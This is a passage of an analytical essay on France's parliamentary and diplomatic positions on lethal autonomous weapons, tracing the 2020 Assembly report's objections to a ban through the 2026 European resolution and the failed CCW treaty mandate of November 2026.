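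The two ministries sent nearly the same reply, in January and March 2019. Both opposed opening negotiations immediately, because no international definition existed and the states able to build such weapons would very probably not ratify a treaty. They questioned the value of a preventive norm shared only by the least concerned states. The armed forces ministry added that the technology was not close. The foreign ministry left this point out, so the government's case did not depend on the claim that became the rapporteurs' first objection a year later.

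Ambassador Hwang explained to the mission that a country accepts an arms control constraint only if its rivals accept it too, so all the military powers concerned must be "on board". The rapporteurs contrasted this with two treaties that major military powers had not joined. The 1997 Ottawa convention on anti-personnel mines had 164 parties, but not the United States, Russia, India or Pakistan. Those four had also declined to join the 2008 Oslo convention on cluster munitions, as had China, Israel and South Korea. Claire Legras called the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons a "counter-model".

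France had not always insisted on this condition. The Campaign recalled that French officials had at first defended cluster munitions as militarily indispensable and existing law as sufficient. France did not initially support the Oslo process, but it later joined, signed the convention in 2008 without the major powers, and by 2016 had destroyed its stocks, more than two years early. The rapporteurs answered that autonomous weapons might significantly affect the strategic balance, so France could not alone accept limits on them. This distinction is serious but hard to reconcile with their claim that no army was interested in fully autonomous weapons.

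Ban treaties can also influence states that never sign them. The Campaign argued that a treaty stigmatises a weapon, which puts off investors and makes export licences harder to get. Its example was the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, which decided in 2016 to stop making them. The stigma seems to have influenced the United States in peacetime, but much less once a major war was under way. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine, where both sides were already using them. President Obama restricted American use of landmines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed in 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

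Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn from the Ottawa convention, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the convention for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow this. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reported that Finland was moving to restart domestic landmine production. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, argues that the plan endangers civilians and erodes humanitarian protections.

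All five countries border Russia and cited the worsening security situation. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a report by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examined why Finland had changed its mind. It found several causes, including political shifts in Finland and the United States, but gave most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the invasion of Ukraine. This is better evidence for the rapporteurs' third objection than anything they could cite in 2020, because it suggests that a state may keep to a ban its dangerous neighbour has refused only for as long as it feels safe.

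The experience with landmines does not settle the matter for autonomous weapons. Armies know what landmines are good for, and some wanted them back, but a weapon that no army has learned to rely on should be easier to give up. Joining a treaty does not guarantee restraint either. Russia belongs to the CCW and to its amended protocol on mines, which restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them, yet it has mined large parts of Ukraine. The Campaign credited the Ottawa convention with cutting the number of victims tenfold between the 1990s and 2013, but admitted that harm from mines had since increased. Global Rift gives Landmine Monitor's count for 2025 as at least 6,929 people killed or injured, the most since 2020. That figure includes other explosives left over from wars, so it is a poor measure of the treaty's effect.

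Legras argued that a ban on states would not stop armed groups from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that this would discourage military powers from joining. The argument adds little, because terrorists would ignore France's political declaration just as readily. The Campaign saw the same danger as a reason for a ban, because once somebody has written the software, others can copy it cheaply. It argued that the way to keep the software from armed groups is to stop states and companies from developing it.

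### A Europe that limited itself alone

De Ganay and Gouttefarde felt most strongly about their last objection. They feared that Europeans, who worried more than others about the ethics, would restrict themselves while less scrupulous states kept developing the weapons. Gouttefarde liked to tell witnesses that one should not go on improving the candle while others invent electricity. In Washington, several people had told the rapporteurs that if autonomous systems could save a single American soldier, there was no need to debate whether to develop them. The deputy Thomas Gassilloud reminded his colleagues that France had mishandled its debate on drones about ten years earlier and was still trying to catch up.

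The day before the committee met, the rapporteurs had said in the *Journal du Dimanche* that if the EU alone accepted a moratorium, it would fall irretrievably behind in military capability. Christophe Blanchet asked them how far behind it would fall. Gouttefarde replied that France should invest to avoid losing ground and regretted the smaller Defence Fund, but gave no estimate.

Few people were proposing what he feared. The European Parliament wanted an international treaty. The Campaign did also ask France for national laws against fully autonomous weapons, but France had already renounced these weapons in public statements. In 2013 it told the UN that it neither had nor planned robotic weapons able to open fire autonomously, and in 2018 President Macron declared himself "categorically opposed" to letting machines decide to kill. A law in the same terms would have denied French industry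 only what the president had already given up. Europe would fall behind only if the ban also covered supervised weapons or the research behind them, so this objection depends on the earlier one about loose wording.

Bastien Lachaud thought the fear of falling behind had distorted the whole report. In his annex he praised the rapporteurs' work but saw a contradiction in wanting to limit SALA while promoting research on military AI. The two aims do not strictly conflict, since a government can fund supervised weapons and oppose unsupervised ones. His stronger argument was that when a country seeks an advantage from the technology it is negotiating about, others take this as a sign that the talks are a delaying tactic or a formality. The Campaign had made a similar complaint about Neuron, a French-led combat drone whose objectives include recognising ground targets autonomously.

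Lachaud wanted France to argue for ambitious limits on developing lethal autonomous weapons and a prohibition on their proliferation, with internationally recognised "red lines" for specific cases, but he did not explicitly ask for a preventive ban. He was also less favourable to a European approach than the rapporteurs, because he thought research on such disruptive technology should remain purely national and that France's credibility depended on its strategic independence, above all from the United States.

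### What a narrow ban would cost

If states banned only weapons that set their own missions and operate under no human command, France would give up nothing it planned to have. It would also benefit because the ban would bind other states, which France's own legal review does not. The Campaign pointed out that few states carry out such reviews and that national procedures differ.

A ban would have some drawbacks. Once negotiations began, other governments could push for a wider text, and France might have to choose between a treaty it disliked and walking out. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, since the difference between a supervised and an unsupervised weapon may be a software setting. A government that suspected a rival of cheating might want to study the banned weapon to defend itself, though negotiators could allow for this, as the Defence Fund rules did for countermeasures.

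A ban this narrow might also achieve very little. It would prohibit weapons that hardly anyone intended to build, and governments could then claim to have dealt with killer robots while fielding machines that choose their own targets under nominal supervision. Banning those machines would protect more people, but armies would resist it much more strongly. The rapporteurs argued that SALA, narrowly defined, did not exist, and that a ban was dangerous because it might use a broad definition, but they never assessed a ban drafted to their own definition.

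### Leaving the convention

Bénédicte Jeannerod of Human Rights Watch told the mission that the most effective route to a strong treaty would probably be to negotiate outside the CCW, either in the UN General Assembly or in an independent process like those that produced the Ottawa and Oslo conventions. Without the CCW's consensus rule, she said, states could go "faster and aim higher". In August 2018, a majority of states at the CCW talks wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States were opposed. Because decisions required consensus, the meeting recommended only more discussion.

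The rapporteurs replied that an independent process would lose the United States, Russia and China, and that stopping the Geneva talks would throw away their first results. They had a point about participation, but the same powers could block any agreement in the CCW, and France was in effect making its support for a treaty depend on the governments least likely to want one. The choice was also less stark than the rapporteurs suggested. As they noted themselves, landmines come under both the Ottawa convention and a CCW protocol, so a stricter treaty among willing states need not replace weaker rules that the major powers accept.

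The ICRC took no side on the choice of forum. Kathleen Lawand described it as "agnostic", provided the process worked and produced concrete results fairly soon. But it asked for more than the French government did. It wanted a text specifically on autonomous weapons, in which states would set clearly defined limits on autonomy in the light of humanitarian law and ethics. It wanted these rules to have legal content, and its request did not depend on states first agreeing what a SALA was.

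Gouttefarde was closer to this position than the report's language suggests. In committee, the communist deputy André Chassaigne asked what France expected from a treaty beyond the eleven principles. Gouttefarde said he hoped the principles would begin a move from soft law to harder law, "formalised in a treaty". He later said France would not object to somewhat more binding instruments built on the principles. He therefore disagreed with the Campaign less about whether to have a treaty than about how soon to negotiate it, which weapons it should cover, and whether the United States and Russia should be able to veto it.

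## What the report proposed, and the French position since 2020

De Ganay and Gouttefarde wanted the CCW's parties to end their 2021 review conference with a solemn political declaration or a resolution on autonomous weapons. They thought an agreement was within reach. States had just endorsed the eleven guiding principles, and Ambassador Hwang told the two deputies that the Franco-German proposal was the only structured one on norms. Claire Legras, the defence ministry's legal director, also thought states would make a good start by drawing up good practices from their discussions.

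Hwang did not rule out fully autonomous weapons in the future, so France wanted to combine the political commitment with regular checks on the technology. Experts from all the parties would meet once a year to debate what had changed. De Ganay and Gouttefarde supported this idea and also wanted the European Union to adopt the Franco-German position. EU governments were divided, and Finland's new coalition government wanted to ban weapons based on artificial intelligence. The rapporteurs were still confident of a common position, because every member state opposed fully autonomous weapons and wanted humans to control lethal functions.

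The report also proposed giving the French state more say in what researchers studied, since none of the work funded at three new AI institutes had concerned defence. It called for more research on data processing and learning algorithms, and for help for robotics firms that foreign companies might buy, such as Shark Robotics, whose Colossus robot had helped fight the fire at Notre-Dame. It argued that France also had to keep studying autonomy to judge what other powers could do and adapt its defences.

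### The draft resolution and its reception

The rapporteurs' draft resolution had six points, in which the Assembly would:

1. recall France's narrow definition of SALA, based on lethality and full autonomy;
2. recall that France does not favour developing such weapons;
3. affirm its members' attachment to international humanitarian law;
4. support further negotiations in the CCW, as the only relevant forum for effective rules;
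5. call for a "realistic and pragmatic" European position, built on Franco-German dialogue, that avoids any risk of falling behind;
6. ask the government to support French and European spending on defence AI, notably through the European Defence Fund.

The draft resolution is weaker than the report. In the report, the rapporteurs wrote that they were fiercely opposed to fully autonomous weapons, but in the resolution they wrote only that France is not in favour of them. They also left their two most specific diplomatic proposals, the political declaration and the annual expert review, out of the resolution.

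The defence committee received the report warmly on 22 July 2020. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2020), nobody at the meeting argued for a preventive ban. Bastien Lachaud, the mission's dissenter, is not on the attendance list. Several members were more pessimistic than the rapporteurs. Olivier Becht pointed out that the Rafale fighter already launches decoys automatically when a missile approaches. He said that if it became possible to fire back at the attacker automatically too, armies would do so, because whoever refused would lose the fight. Jean-Louis Thiériot also expected the weapons to appear one day. He doubted that states would agree on a treaty while they were dismantling older arms control agreements, and suggested a code of good practice like the Montreux Document on private military companies. Gouttefarde,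 who had helped negotiate that document for France, replied that the Geneva talks were moving in that direction.

Thomas Gassilloud feared that governments would go to war more readily if they risked machines instead of soldiers. Gouttefarde thought this likely only if machines fought each other. He was more worried that fighting would spread to new territory, as it had when the United States used drones over Yemen and Pakistan.

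Jacques Marilossian asked about the drones that will accompany the SCAF, Europe's planned combat aircraft, because an enemy could jam their data links. Gouttefarde said these drones would be the closest thing to autonomous weapons, since avoiding interception might mean cutting the links. A drone that selects targets after its operators have cut the link is very hard to distinguish from the L5 weapon that France said it would never want.

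The committee did not vote on the draft resolution. De Ganay and Gouttefarde said they would send it to their colleagues for signature within days, and Gouttefarde expected a debate in the full Assembly. The Assembly does not seem to have adopted the resolution. *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, by the Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich (2026), reviews the French parliament's earlier work on the subject and cites the 2020 report but no resolution.

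### From a political declaration to two tiers

At the December 2021 review conference, the parties agreed only that the GGE should meet for another ten days in 2022. They did not make the commitment the rapporteurs had hoped for.

On 29 April 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected lethal autonomous weapons (SALA) but accepted lethal weapons that incorporate some autonomy under human command (SALIA). According to Pribetich, a SALIA operates within strict limits, in situations people have foreseen, and a human makes the final decision to engage. A weapon that can change those limits by itself, or act without human validation, is a SALA.

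On this wording the ethics committee was stricter than the rapporteurs, whose category of semi-autonomous weapons (SALSA) included L4 machines that decide to fire while a supervisor watches. If a human must take the final decision, an L4 weapon is not a SALIA. In June 2026, however, Constance Le Grip, a deputy from President Macron's party, wanted the SALIA category to protect missile defences already in service, some of which can fire by themselves. She and her co-signatories explained that France judges the degree and timing of human control case by case. Control can include checking the data, evaluating the system, and limiting where and for how long it operates. The more control people exercise beforehand, they wrote, the more autonomy they can allow afterwards. On that reading, most of the human control might take place before the weapon has found a target.

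In July 2022 France, Germany and five other European states presented the GGE with a two-tier approach. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions so that people kept appropriate control and remained accountable.

The prohibition in this proposal is essentially the ban that the rapporteurs rejected in 2020, when they called it futile for states to renounce weapons that France said did not exist. The French government did not simply adopt its critics' position, however. The prohibition uses roughly the rapporteurs' narrow definition, so it would not affect existing missile defences or research. The proposal also includes rules for other weapons, which addresses the rapporteurs' complaint that a ban would do nothing about growing autonomy. The prohibition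 covers less than the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted, because a supervised machine that picks its own human targets could still be legal.

The rapporteurs would have accepted a political promise to renounce SALA, but the same promise in a treaty would be a preventive ban. By 2026 Le Grip and her colleagues said they supported a legally binding instrument, provided that states negotiated it in the CCW. The president's party had therefore accepted the kind of prohibition the rapporteurs opposed, while keeping their definition of SALA and their choice of forum.

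Pribetich thought the line between SALA and SALIA was too formal and easy to get round, because governments could build weapons just short of the limit and make them more autonomous once a war began. He compared this, with reservations, to a state staying just below a nuclear threshold. This is a serious problem for the two-tier approach, since changing a setting could move the same drone from the regulated category to the forbidden one.

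France eventually got a political declaration, but outside the CCW. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, 27 states pledged not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2026). The commitment is close to what the rapporteurs had wanted in 2021, but far fewer states joined it than belong to the CCW, and they had wanted all the major military powers to take part.

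### Votes in New York and a draft in Geneva

France also voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, in December 2023, and for another in December 2024, which passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. The 2024 resolution provided for consultations in New York, open to all states. The Assembly adopted a further resolution on 1 December 2025. None of these resolutions was binding or moved the negotiations out of Geneva, so France could vote for the 2023 and 2024 texts while still preferring to negotiate in the CCW.

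In Geneva the GGE was working on a "rolling text", a draft revised as the talks went on. Pribetich used the version of 12 May 2025 (a later one dates from 5 June 2026) and adopted the group's definition of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. This is much broader than the definition in the 2020 resolution, because the weapon need not set its own mission or be beyond recall. An L4 weapon would qualify. France had less reason to fear a broad definition under a two-tier approach, because the definition would determine which weapons the rules cover, and other provisions would determine which ones states must give up.

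Several states said in September 2025 they wanted to continue on the basis of the draft. Pribetich's resolution optimistically describes the draft as a foundation of consensus, but he told his colleagues in July 2026 that the parties remained deeply divided over both the definition and the need for a treaty.

### The Assembly returns to the question

The Socialist group tabled resolution no. 2748 on 5 May 2026. It was a European resolution, which lets the Assembly give its opinion on EU matters without binding the government. Pribetich and his co-signatories wanted a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They asked the EU institutions to take up the idea and the French government to put it on the EU's agenda. They also wanted France to promote negotiations in the CCW, back any UN Security Council initiative to prohibit and regulate the weapons, and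 support a conference of like-minded states that would declare their intention to negotiate.

Pribetich did not want to ban military AI, which he considered useful for intelligence, logistics and protecting troops. He argued that without common rules, each government would add autonomy for fear that its rivals were doing so. Pierre Fossier, the scientific director of the defence company Thales, told him that building a crude autonomous weapon takes few resources, so armed groups might do it. Like the Campaign, Pribetich thought a treaty could influence states that never joined it. He added that clear limits would help industry because companies would know what they could develop.

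The European affairs committee examined seventeen amendments on 17 June 2026, thirteen of them from Le Grip and her co-signatories. It adopted eight and rejected six. Two were withdrawn, and one lapsed when the committee deleted the paragraph it concerned. Many of the arguments had already been made in 2020.

Le Grip revived the objection that a broad definition could cover weapons France relied on. The committee accepted her amendment excluding SALIA from the definition. Pribetich supported it and gave a guided missile as an example of a SALIA. This was an easy case, because people choose the missile's target. The amendment's sponsors had mentioned missile defences, where the machine may choose the target, but the committee did not discuss whether those were under human control when they fired automatically.

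The committee did discuss what human control should mean. Le Grip wanted to replace "effective" control with "appropriate" control, because she thought "effective" implied that a human had to intervene directly and continuously throughout a mission. Pribetich disagreed. He said control is effective if a person understands the system's limits, can spot its errors, has time to intervene and has the power to stop it. He noted that the EU's AI Act already requires effective oversight of some high-risk systems, although the act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The committee kept "effective". Pribetich's test is more useful for fast weapons because it considers whether the operator has time to intervene as well as whether there is an off switch. It is also hard to reconcile with the SALIA amendment, which was meant to protect systems such as automatic missile defences, because nobody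 can review each of their shots in the seconds available.

The fear of hampering research also came up again. Le Grip proposed an amendment as a reminder that states should regulate the uses of military AI and not the research. She cited a second opinion by the defence ethics committee, from January 2025, and warned that Europe already regulated heavily. Pribetich, a former researcher, answered that a team told to develop an autonomous killing machine will end up producing one, and that many researchers in private companies would be relieved not to have that objective. The amendment was rejected in committee. Le Grip and Pribetich were partly talking about different things, since a rule against setting that objective would still allow general work on robotics and machine vision.

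In 2020 Gouttefarde wanted a common EU position. In 2026 Le Grip, from the same political family, persuaded the committee to delete both paragraphs addressed to the EU institutions, arguing that states should negotiate where all the powers concerned were present. Pribetich's alternative, a request that the EU Council draw up a common position, lapsed as a result. The resolution's title still called for a common European position, but its operative paragraphs no longer contained a request to draw one up. Aurélien Saintoul of La France insoumise remarked that a Macronist had won with the votes of the far right. Jordan Guitton of the Rassemblement national was pleased to hear Macron's party defend national sovereignty.

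The sharpest disagreement was over the CCW. Le Grip considered it the only competent forum and tried to delete the proposed conference of like-minded states, which she called an unidentified diplomatic and legal object. In writing, she repeated the rapporteurs' case against a treaty without the major powers and added that a parallel process could weaken the GGE. Pribetich agreed that negotiations should take place in the CCW, but said thirteen years of talks had shown that unanimity was impossible there. He argued that willing states should go ahead when an institution is blocked. Saintoul went further and called the French position hypocritical, saying France knew that Russia would refuse any progress in the CCW. He also wanted to discuss openly whether states that renounced these weapons would really lose wars to states that kept them. The committee rejected Le Grip's amendment and kept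 the conference.

None of the speakers repeated the rapporteurs' first objection, that banning lethal autonomous weapons systems (SALA) was futile because they did not exist, although their existence was still disputed. Pribetich wrote that fully autonomous weapons in the strict sense remained limited and that experts disagreed about whether any were operational, but he told the committee that armies were already using killer robots in some conflicts. According to the resolution, they are expected in the very near future. Deputies who thought the weapons did not yet exist now saw that as a reason to act quickly.

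### The foreign affairs committee

The committee adopted the amended resolution, and the foreign affairs committee took it up on 15 July. Speakers for the Rassemblement national, the Socialists, the Ecologists and the centrist groups MoDem, Horizons and LIOT announced their support. Horizons made its vote conditional on keeping the distinction between SALA and SALIA. The Rassemblement national regretted that the text diluted the French position in a European doctrine.

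Vincent Ledoux, from Macron's party, asked how an ambitious treaty could also attract the major powers. He divided governments almost exactly as the rapporteurs had done in 2020, with some twenty states wanting an immediate ban. By 2026 this division poorly described the balance in Geneva, where many more states wanted some kind of binding instrument, though not all of them wanted an outright ban. Pribetich did not say how to win over the major powers, but replied that deputies were not negotiators and that French diplomats could use a clear vote.

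Saintoul and the Ecologist Jean-Louis Roumégas raised a problem that was hardly discussed in the 2020 debate. They cited Israel's use in Gaza of software such as Lavender and Gospel, which proposes targets for humans to approve. Saintoul referred to an article in which the Israeli researcher Ori Schwarz said people sometimes approved a strike in only twenty seconds. Such software is not a SALA, because a person formally takes the decision. If the deputies' account is right, this practice could continue under either a rule requiring human approval or a ban on weapons outside human control.

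The committee adopted two amendments by Saintoul, adding references to the ethics committee's 2025 opinion and to the Paris declaration. He wanted the opinion mentioned because he thought it had weakened the 2021 position by allowing armies to vary a weapon's degree of automation with the circumstances. Pribetich saw it as continuing the earlier opinion. Alain David, who chaired the meeting, said the adopted text would become the Assembly's final resolution unless someone requested a debate in the chamber within fifteen days, according to the Assemblée nationale.

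### The review conference of November 2026

In the June version, the deputies asked France and the other parties to promote opening treaty negotiations at the CCW's next review conference. Halfway through that conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. France was not among the states leading the effort. Those were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, and they wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*.

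The attempt failed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session. Diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked the mandate, and the talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The parties instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that, according to Bot Mutiny, may contain no legal obligations.

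This mandate is fairly close to what de Ganay and Gouttefarde had recommended. It keeps Russia, China and the United States in the talks, and it could lead to a political commitment. But they had expected that commitment in 2021, and five years later the parties had agreed only to keep drafting. A large majority favoured a treaty, but this had made no difference because any one government could still refuse.

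The result strengthens Pribetich's argument for a conference of willing states. Le Grip had feared that such a conference would distract from the GGE's work, but that objection is weaker now that the group has missed its best opportunity in years. Her other objection still holds, because Russia would be no more likely to join a treaty negotiated without it.
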